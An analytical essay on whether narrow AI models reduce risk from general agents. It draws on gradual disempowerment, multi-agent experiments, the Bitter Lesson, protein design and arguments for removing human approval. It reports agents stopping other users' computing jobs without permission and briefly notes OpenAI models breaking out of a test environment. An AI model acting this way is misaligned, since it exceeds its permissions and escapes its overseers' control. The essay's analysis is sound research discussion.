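Many narrow models could still lead to the same result if together they took over one task after another. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. A long period of high wages and useful narrow tools would therefore not rule out their scenario. To see whether it was happening, one would have to measure how much important work still needed people, and a count of narrow models would be a poor substitute. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

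The sharpest criticism of the scenario comes from Jedlička (2026), who points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that all its feedback reinforces the danger. People who saw themselves losing influence would probably organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. That would make resistance harder, but not impossible. Jedlička still expects sudden reversals and serious social conflict, which could begin before advanced AI arrives, simply because people expect it to.

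### Would the damage stay limited?

The crash and the petrol prices did limited, reversible damage. A five-second trading pause halted the fall in the E-mini, and exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices. Drivers paid too much for petrol, but a regulator could ban the software. None of the programs did anything to prevent people from switching them off. A supporter of the concentration view can therefore accept the points about feedback and collusion and still argue that only a capable general agent could turn such a failure into a catastrophe.

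This reply is strong, but it depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The exchange could stop all E-mini trading from one place, and a few seconds without trading harmed nobody. The operators of an electricity grid can't suspend supply while they work out why their control programs are interacting badly.

Slow damage may also go unnoticed. The pricing software spread in 2017, but Assad and colleagues did not release their working paper until 2020, and they needed statistical methods to work out who was using it. A safeguard that reacts to a sudden fall in prices would not have detected a gradual rise in margins.

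People's reactions can also make the damage worse. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Their report is about general agents, but insurers might respond the same way to a large failure of narrow systems.

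Narrow systems could plausibly cause severe disruption where they control essential services, react to each other quickly and cannot be paused safely. That could count as a catastrophe under Chin's definition, which includes severe disruption of the global order. The evidence that they could cause extinction or permanent loss of control is much weaker, because the scenarios with those outcomes depend on AI that can do most of what people do.

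### When the interacting systems are general agents

Replacing narrow programs with general agents would not necessarily prevent bad interactions. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five frontier models on 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The models could easily handle each request on its own, so poor results would point to a failure of coordination.

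The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them. For the computing budget and the code queue, the figures are the value the agents achieved as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, after the best fix |
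|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the single agent with four or eight users |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

The teams failed in different ways. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group could do better while the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk did worse.

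In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. Repeating failed runs with Opus 5 unchanged fulfilled the request in 45.5% of cases. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages raised this to 73.1%.

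Like the pause at the Chicago exchange, that block is a rule of the shared platform and requires no change to the agents or programs that use it. For the clinic, the remedy was instead clearer instructions to each agent, and for the computing budget it was a lead agent that told the others which jobs mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues caution that people can't count on a lead agent where systems interact without anyone having planned it.

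The experiments did not include narrow programs, and their scenarios were designed to create conflicts over resources, so the results can't show whether general agents interact better or worse than narrow ones. But they do show that the ability to understand language and negotiate doesn't reliably prevent coordination failures. A single general agent running everything would avoid many of these failures, but everyone would depend on it. If each bank, shop and hospital had its own general agent instead, the danger from interactions would remain even if no narrow models were still in use.

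## Whether general models will displace specialized ones

Banks and hospitals may one day give general models the jobs that narrow ones do now. If that prediction is right, most of today's narrow models are in use only because they haven't been replaced yet, and it would be a mistake to draw conclusions about advanced AI from their continued use. People who expect this shift often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, but the essay makes a different claim.

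### What Sutton claimed

Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers can do little to improve a system except build in human knowledge of the subject, which helps in the short term. But within a few years much more computing power becomes available. Systems full of human knowledge then tend to stop improving, and simpler ones that can use the extra power overtake them. Sutton accepted that researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but he argued that in practice each takes time away from the other, and that built-in knowledge makes a system more complicated and harder to scale up.

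According to Sutton, the two methods that seem to scale without limit are *search*, which means trying out many possibilities, and *learning* from data or experience. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. Researchers had tried hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, but their efforts proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search on a large scale. The new Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

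In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition contest. The entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers used to program systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Modern neural networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image, and they perform much better.

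All these winners were narrow. Kasparov's opponent could play only chess, and a speech recogniser can't identify a face. Sutton used "general" to describe a method for building systems that works in many fields, however many tasks each finished system can do. Meta's GEM, which learns to rank advertisements using as much computation as a large language model, is therefore a good example of the bitter lesson. The narrow models that Sutton would expect to lose are more like the old formulas for predicting reoffending, which add up a few hand-picked factors.

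| | One job | Many jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the knowledge | Chess programs built on human understanding; vision systems with hand-designed features | Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people have written since the 1980s |
| Search or learning supplies most of it | The 1997 chess program; Meta's GEM | GPT-6 and other general language models |

Sutton's evidence shows that methods based on search and learning beat methods based on built-in human knowledge. To predict that general models will replace specialised ones, we would need evidence that general systems beat specialised systems when both use search and learning, and none of his four cases makes that comparison.

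A broader reading of Sutton's essay does cover specialized models. Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. Engineers who restrict a model to payment data are also building in a human judgement that nothing outside payments will help. A model that learned from everything might find useful connections that the engineers missed. This is plausible, but it is a new hypothesis and needs its own evidence. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a commentary on the essay, the economist DeLong (2025) agrees that computation plus general methods keeps winning and asks how far the range of problems suited to them extends.

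### From general methods to general models

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) applied Sutton's point about methods to models. It cited him for the claim that generic models that make better use of computation have "tended to overtake more specialized domain-specific approaches", eventually. The paper introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters. Gato was trained on text, captioned images and 604 tasks, which included playing Atari video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned to predict what came next in one long sequence of words, pieces of images, button presses and arm movements.

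Gato did not overtake the specialists. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. In the simulated tasks, most of the experts were programs trained on a single environment, and Gato had learned by imitating them. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games, but the single-game programs still outperformed it. A version that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44 games. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they thought that a larger network or a different kind of training might close the gap with the single-game programs.

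*SEAgent* (2025) suggests that a general model can overtake specialized ones. It aimed to produce one agent that could operate several desktop programs, but training an agent on all of them at once gave worse results than training a separate agent for each. *SEAgent* therefore trained the specialists first, used records of their successes to teach one general agent, and let that agent practise further. The general agent then outperformed the specialists' combined results. The similarity of desktop programs probably helped, since an agent that learns to use menus in one can use them in another.

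Skills with less in common can interfere with each other. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the general language model Qwen to output protein structures. Its accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 more wrong answers. Qwen also needed a specialised component, trained beforehand, to generate the structures. Better training might avoid the loss in accuracy, but the problem doesn't arise for a model that only predicts protein structures.

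### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

Even if general models are no more accurate than specialized ones, they may be a cheaper way to automate many tasks. Matthew Barnett made this argument in his 2023 retrospective on Drexler's report. He had taken the services picture to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, and that automation would spread slowly through the economy. That made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny. It becomes very wasteful if good performance takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, because each model has to relearn many of the same things.

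Barnett uses invented figures to illustrate the waste in building a separate model for each task. In the example, automating any task separately costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For *n* tasks, the separate models cost *n* trillion dollars, while the general model and its adaptations cost 0.999 + 0.001*n* trillion dollars.

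| Tasks automated | Separate models | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The first task costs the same either way, but each further task costs almost nothing with the general route. On these figures, companies would quickly go from automating almost nothing to a point where they could automate almost anything. Innovation would then come in one big lump, which Barnett noted was the opposite of Robin Hanson's prediction. Barnett added that generality comes in degrees. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly all human work would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. Even the lower figure is a large increase for one step, though Barnett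 thought progress would still be very fast.

The result depends on the assumption that tasks share 99.9% of their cost. If they shared only half, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion with a general model, which is still cheaper but no longer by a factor of ten. The example also assumes that every task is enormously expensive. A bank can train a gradient-boosting fraud model for far less than it costs to develop a leading language model, so it has much less to gain from sharing costs. Barnett's argument works best for tasks such as law or programming, where a model needs broad knowledge before it is useful.

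Barnett drew three further conclusions that affect risk. Only a few companies can supply the best general models, because the fixed cost is high. He thought that a company using a hundredth of the leader's computation would have almost no customers. The success of open-weight models suggests that he overstated this, although Trout and colleagues' figures show that a few providers still dominate.

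Most important AI systems would also be built on a handful of base models, so many products could share the same flaws. But a government would have only a few developers to supervise, and Barnett thought this advantage roughly offset the danger. Critics replied that sharing a base model also undermines the services picture, because many copies of one model have the same values and memories and might act together. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and was not coordinating with its copies. That was true in 2023, but it is less reassuring now that companies run general models as teams of agents.

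Barnett's last point explains why narrow models might survive anyway. A large general model costs more to run, so after adapting it to a task, a company will want to compress it as far as it can without spoiling the results. How far it can compress the model depends on the task. He thought a model acting as a chief executive would benefit from as much generality as possible, while a translator could manage with much less.

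The volume of work matters too. Suppose, with invented prices, that a narrow fraud model costs $2 million to build and $0.00001 per payment to run. Adapting a general model costs only $100,000, but it then costs $0.001 per payment. If both are equally accurate, their total costs are equal after *n* payments, where:

2,000,000 + 0.00001*n* = 100,000 + 0.001*n*

*n* = 1,900,000 ÷ 0.00099 ≈ 1.9 billion.

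A shop with 100 million payments would spend about $200,000 on the general model and $2 million on the narrow one. A card network with 10 billion payments would spend $10.1 million on the general model and $2.1 million on the narrow one. If running the general model became ten times cheaper, the break-even point would rise to about 21 billion payments, and the card network would switch to the general model too. So one company can drop its narrow model while another keeps using one, even if the two kinds of model can do the same things.

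### BloombergGPT and the fraud scorers

An early case of displacement came in finance. In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from the company's own archives, and it did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size. GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier. When researchers compared the two later that year, GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests they tried, even though it was a general model.

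BloombergGPT and GPT-4 both learned by predicting text, and GPT-4 almost certainly used far more computation. So in this case more computation beat more specialised data, which is close to what Sutton would have predicted. A specialised model of GPT-4's size might have matched or beaten it, but Bloomberg, which served only one industry, had little reason to pay for one.

Yet most financial firms in the Cambridge survey were still using classical machine learning nearly three years later. BloombergGPT was vulnerable because, like GPT-4, it read text and answered questions about it. A fraud scorer works on columns of payment data, and a model that reads English better isn't automatically better at detecting fraud in that data.

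### Designing proteins with GPT-6

Biology is a harder test for general models because its specialised models are very good. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. To design a protein that attaches to a target, researchers first choose a shape, then find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. They discard unpromising candidates using a computer and test the rest in a laboratory.

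On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. OpenAI had asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins for five targets by reasoning and writing ordinary code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

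The usual comparison is with RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023) reported a success rate of 19% across 475 designs, 95 for each of five targets. With samples of this size, the uncertainty from chance is about 3.5 percentage points either way for each rate, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. The division of labour was also similar, since RFdiffusion leaves the choice of sequence to another program.

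But the two laboratories ran different experiments. RFdiffusion's developers counted a design as a success only if, at a set concentration, it bound at least half as strongly as a known binder. OpenAI pointed out that a hit rate depends heavily on how one defines binding and how strictly one screens the candidates beforehand. In the earlier paper, RFdiffusion's success rate was about a hundred times that of an older method, but its developers attributed only a factor of ten to RFdiffusion itself and the other factor of ten to better screening. A difference in screening could therefore easily produce the gap between 10.9% and 19%, or hide a larger one.

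The choice of targets also matters. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 successes for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. RFdiffusion's developers had also used the last three targets, which account for only nine of GPT-6.2's 35 successes. If OpenAI divided its designs evenly among the five targets, about 193 were for the shared three, and under 5% of those succeeded. That would make the general model look considerably worse than the headline figures do.

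Other results look better for OpenAI's models:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a specified overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| New small proteins that bound in the laboratory | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion, in separate tests) |

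The first three rows are scores calculated by computer, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. An unreleased internal model scored the 43.7%, while GPT-6.2's shape designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. For a second round of laboratory tests, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 small antibodies with rewritten binding loops, 128 (70%) bound their targets. This is easier than designing an antibody from nothing, because nature or earlier researchers had already found one that works. OpenAI's models remain weaker than specialised ones at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence.

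A general model also takes instructions in ordinary language. A biologist can ask for a certain number of spiral segments, or require that a particular amino acid end up buried when the protein binds. RFdiffusion can't take such instructions, and some laboratories might accept a lower hit rate to be able to give them. 凤凰网 was more sceptical, noting that specialised models still handled the steps that decide success, from writing the sequence to screening. It concluded that OpenAI's claim to need no specialised models applied only to the first half of the process.

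Specialised models are also improving. *Latent-X* (2025) reports higher hit rates for another specialised design model than for RFdiffusion under identical conditions, so RFdiffusion's 2023 result is no longer the right standard. General and specialised models also compete at predicting which mutations improve a protein. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes PG-LLM, a benchmark that gave 13 general models 276 mutation-ranking tasks without tools or structural data. The best of them outperformed most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialist. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) reports a new specialist record on ProteinGym, the source of most of those tasks. The average correlation between predicted and measured rankings rose by 0.038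 to 0.556, where 1 would be perfect.

General models have therefore come close to specialized ones in this field, even though most of their training was on other subjects. They still did worse in two of the hardest comparisons, the laboratory tests and the mutation rankings.

### A specialised model for hurricanes

General models have not displaced specialized ones in weather forecasting so far. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) announced that its WeatherNext model could give an extra day of warning, because a three-day forecast is now about as good as a two-day forecast used to be. The company released the model openly.

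Independent checks support the company's claims. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) cites figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, showing that DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. This was the model's second season in the lead, and it also beat the center's official track forecasts.

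Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, gives the example of Hurricane Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, in early October. Conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, whereas DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence, but DeepMind's model was also more accurate on average over the season. The National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025.

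WeatherNext is a clear example of both the bitter lesson and a narrow model's success. Conventional forecasting programs use physical equations that scientists worked out over generations, and a network that learned from past weather has now overtaken them. (Physics still helps indirectly, because scientists normally use physical models to fill gaps in the weather records on which such networks train.) Its developer, Google DeepMind, also makes Gemini, one of the leading general models, and could have tried to forecast hurricanes with that, but it evidently thought a dedicated model was worth building.

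This doesn't show that a general model would be less accurate, because Lowry compared only dedicated forecasting systems. A general model might also reach the same accuracy by running WeatherNext as a tool, as agents already do with other specialised programs. But one of the best AI companies built WeatherNext and was still developing new versions in 2026, which counts against the claim that specialised models are merely old ones that nobody has replaced yet.

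### What displacement would say about risk

A general model can become more capable than a narrow one long before it replaces the narrow one in use. In the card network example, the network keeps the narrow model because that saves $8 million, and would do so even if the general model were slightly more accurate. We can therefore learn about prices from the narrow model's continued use, but almost nothing about whether general models can plan, deceive or break into computers, because the network would make the same choice whether or not they could.

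Displacement would be weak evidence about frontier risk too. If general models became cheap enough to run, companies might replace specialized fraud-scoring models with general ones that were no more capable than last year's. This would still affect risk, because general models would gain access to more payment systems and hospital records, and more products would share the faults of a few base models. But the most capable systems would be as dangerous as before. We could learn where general models had been installed by counting the models they displaced, but we would need to test their abilities separately to know what they might do there.

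If specialised models instead keep their lead in ability, that would be reassuring only about the tasks in question. WeatherNext's lead in hurricane forecasting has no bearing on the abilities that Bengio and colleagues connect with loss of control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. General models already lead in most of those abilities, and companies have little reason to build a specialised competitor. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in the same year that its protein designs had a lower hit rate than RFdiffusion's. A superior specialised model may also be dangerous in itself if it works on biology.

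To settle whether general models are displacing specialised ones in ability or only in price, researchers could compare them on a random sample of the tasks that narrow models do now. The sample would need to be random because developers tend to publish comparisons that flatter their products. For each task, researchers would give the best general model and the best specialised one the same data, without letting the general model call a specialised one. They would score both on cases that arose after the models were trained, so that neither could have memorised the answers. They would run the test once with no spending limit and once with the same budget per decision, then repeat both versions with each new generation of models.

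A fair comparison on proteins would give both models the same targets, number of designs, screening and definition of binding. For hurricanes, it would give a general model the observations that WeatherNext receives and measure how far each forecast is from the storm's actual position. If the general model won with unlimited spending but lost at equal cost, the specialised model would still be used because it costs less, and cheaper computation would probably displace it. If the specialised model won both times and its lead did not shrink over several generations of models, the forecast of displacement would be wrong for that task.

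## Whether profitable narrow models weaken the push toward general agents

Even if specialised models keep their lead, companies may build general agents alongside them. One argument against this is that companies would have little reason to do so if fraud scorers, advertisement rankers and hurricane forecasters already earn most of the money that AI can earn, because a general agent would then add a lot of risk and not much income. Companies that could make enough money from narrow services would build fewer dangerous systems, so the continued use of narrow models would be reassuring.

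### Drexler on the value of agents

Drexler made the most careful version of this argument in *Reframing superintelligence* (2019). He considers two reasons for thinking that AGI agents are practically unavoidable. Self-improving AI might turn into agents more or less by itself, or agents might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. To the first, he answers that AI research can speed itself up across an industry without any self-modifying agent. To the second, he answers that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent, and that no single service needs every ability AI could have. In his view, military and economic competition create demand for these services, but not for one agent that combines them all.

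This argument compares agents with *comprehensive* services, which by definition could do everything an agent could. Today's narrow models can do far less. A company that wants its software rewritten can't buy a narrow model to do it, so it must choose between a general model and human programmers. Until services fill such gaps, the profits from fraud-scoring models only weakly support Drexler's conclusion.

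Drexler also considers whether competition would force people to hand important decisions to AI. He expects this for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares in fractions of a second. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, vaguer criteria and less urgency. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer several excellent options, with the drawbacks and risks of each, and let a person choose. In an emergency, that person could choose quickly by instinct or rely on a response they had approved in advance. United States planners, for example, revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it allows an immediate counterstrike. Drexler concludes that senior leaders will keep their authority unless more powerful people stop trusting them and remove them.

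The line between tactics and strategy can move, however. A petrol station's manager might once have set prices every morning, but when a competitor's software responds to price changes within minutes, pricing becomes tactical for both stations. Many tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy that nobody chose, and a leader who can't judge the options isn't really making the decision. Drexler's point is most convincing for rare, slow decisions such as whether to buy a competitor.

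Drexler never thought that weak incentives would be enough to prevent AGI, because so many people dreamed of building it. In 2023 he attributed the pursuit of a powerful unified agent to inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and bragging rights. Profitable narrow models don't remove these motives.

### Gwern on human approval

The independent researcher Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition and the way AI learns favour agents over tools. A tool computes an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent acts on its answer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which ranks possible routes and leaves the driving to the user.

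Gwern's economic objection is that human approval becomes a bottleneck. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that weren't sped up take a growing share of the time. If an AI system needs nine hours to do a job and a person needs one more to check and approve the result, the job will still take at least an hour however fast the AI becomes.

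| Speed of the AI system | Time with approval | Time without approval | Approval as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 9 hours | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1 hour 54 minutes | 54 minutes | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1 hour 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 92% |

At first, the company would save only a tenth of the time by dropping the human check. If the AI were 100 times faster, the company would save more than nine tenths. So a company can gain more by removing the person as the AI improves.

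People may also eventually make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

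How much a firm loses by waiting for human approval depends on the job. In high-frequency trading, a firm that waits loses the trade. A law firm can usually wait an hour for someone to check a contract, and it can hire more people if it has many contracts, so its main cost is their wages. Removing human checks can also lose a firm money. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it over $400 million in less than an hour in 2012, but argues that no profitable firm in that business could afford to have many people approving trades. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

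### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and computation. Suppose that every payment above a certain amount between $0 and $1,000 is fraudulent, and a model has to find that amount to within $10. If investigators label randomly chosen payments, the model will need roughly 200 labels before the gap around the cut-off shrinks to $10. If the model can choose the payments, it can request a label for a $500 payment first, then for one of $250 or $750, depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After seven labels the range is 1,000 ÷ 2⁷, or about $8. Getting within $1 would take ten labels instead of about 2,000 random ones.

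A model can also spend more computation on the hard parts of a problem. Playing a game can supply examples that no existing dataset contains. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also argues more generally that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

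Gwern uses "action" so broadly that it includes a fraud model choosing which payments investigators should label. Such a model is still narrow and doesn't plan beyond the next label. The company could also leave that choice to a separate program used in development, as Drexler would. The argument about speed applies to narrow models too, since a trading algorithm can act without approval and do nothing but trade. Gwern therefore gives good reasons to expect narrow models to become more *autonomous*, even where they stay narrow and profitable. To explain why companies would want *general* agents, we have to look at the work that narrow models can't do.

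### The return on the next project

A company seeking profit should care about the return it expects from its next investment, not the share of AI's current value that narrow services capture. Profits from narrow models therefore do not necessarily remove the incentive to build agents.

Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from AI, 95% of it from a model that ranks advertisements (these numbers are invented). It has $1 billion to invest and can choose between two projects.

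| Project | Chance of success | Payoff if it succeeds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the ranker | 90% | $1.3 billion | $1.17 billion |
| Build a general agent | 10% | $30 billion | $3 billion |

If the company can afford to lose the money, it should build the agent, and the 95% doesn't affect that decision. A ranker that already works very well may even make the agent more attractive by comparison, because the ranker has little room left to improve.

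Existing profits matter if the agent would take customers from the company's own narrow services. Suppose $22 billion of the $30 billion would come from customers who already pay for the ranker. Success would then add only $8 billion, for an expected gain of $0.8 billion, which is less than the project costs. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, and it is the best reason to think that profitable narrow models discourage companies from building agents. But a start-up has no ranker to protect, so its expected payoff is still $3 billion. If the established company expects a start-up to succeed, it expects to lose those customers anyway, so it has much more reason to build the agent itself. Narrow profits therefore discourage a company mainly when it has no serious competitors.

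The share that narrow services capture would also matter if we measured it against everything AI could *ever* earn. If they had already captured 95% of that, little would remain for any new project. We would then need to know how much valuable work narrow services can't do.

### Freelance work and Anthropic's sales

One measure is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

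A rise of this kind can turn a product from worthless to profitable. Suppose that a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, while an agent costs $20 and someone spends $100 worth of time checking its work. If the work isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost of trying the agent first is:

At 2.5%: 120 + 0.975 × 1,000 = $1,095

At 41.3%: 120 + 0.587 × 1,000 = $707

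In 2025, a client with a freelance project would have done better not to try an AI agent first. A year later, trying the agent first saves 29%, even though it still fails more often than it succeeds. The saving across a whole company would probably be smaller, because freelance clients have already written down what they want, which makes their projects easier to hand over than most jobs. But narrow models such as fraud scorers and weld inspectors couldn't do any of these projects, so the income from them would add to what narrow models earn.

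Anthropic's sales also gave investors good reason to expect a large market for general models, regardless of what banks were doing with their old models. The company sells general models and has no advertising business to support it. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). However, its growth had slowed and it made an operating loss of $567 million, so high revenue does not yet prove a high return.

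### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated for the research organisation RAND how much a whole economy might gain from agents. The study compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers completely, and companies can make more agents by buying more computing hardware. Both worlds use a standard formula for output, *Y*:

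Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. *ω* is the number of average workers one agent can replace, from one to ten. If *ω* is one, there are as many agents as people, and machines and technology stay the same, the labour term doubles and output rises by 57% (2^0.65 = 1.57). Agents also do research, which raises *A*.

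Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Growth per year, average | Growth per year, median | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 its output was about 3.6 times Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents were inefficient and had little computing power.

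The 3.6 may look like a mistake, because compounding the average growth rates over 20 years gives a much smaller ratio:

(1.058 ÷ 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 2.1

The difference arises because a few simulations grew explosively, and compounding magnifies them. Imagine ten simulations in which Tool World always grows by 2%. Agent World grows by 4% in nine of them and by 22% in the tenth, so its average growth is 5.8%, as in the study. Its output ends up 1.5 times Tool World's in the nine ordinary simulations but 36 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is (9 × 1.5 + 36) ÷ 10, or about 4.9. Compounding the study's median growth rates gives a more typical ratio of about 1.7. That is still a large gain, but it is less than half the headline figure.

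The gap also follows largely from how the model defines the two worlds. Tool World needs human workers, and the model uses a US population forecast in which growth slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year. At those rates a workforce would take roughly a century or longer to double, whereas companies can add agents as fast as they can buy hardware. Sytsma accepts that this makes the result unsurprising. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that each is at least as productive as an average worker, and that the economy adjusts without friction.

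In the formula for Tool World, by contrast, AI can raise output only by helping researchers improve technology. A tool that helped an accountant or a nurse work twice as fast would add nothing to output in this formula. Tool World's small advantage over an economy without AI is therefore a poor guide to what good tools could achieve.

Even a perfect estimate of national output would be only a starting point for a company's decision, because companies invest according to what they can charge. If several companies sell similar agents, competition may pass most of the gain to customers. The study therefore makes a clearer case, on generous assumptions, for why a government might want agents than for why any particular company would.

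### Advertising money and frontier models

At two of the largest AI developers, narrow models seem to strengthen the push toward general agents, because their profits help pay for frontier models. Meta is the clearest case. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Narrow models such as GEM help decide which advertisements people see. In its results for the quarter, Meta (2026) announced Muse Wonder, which its founder Mark Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model".

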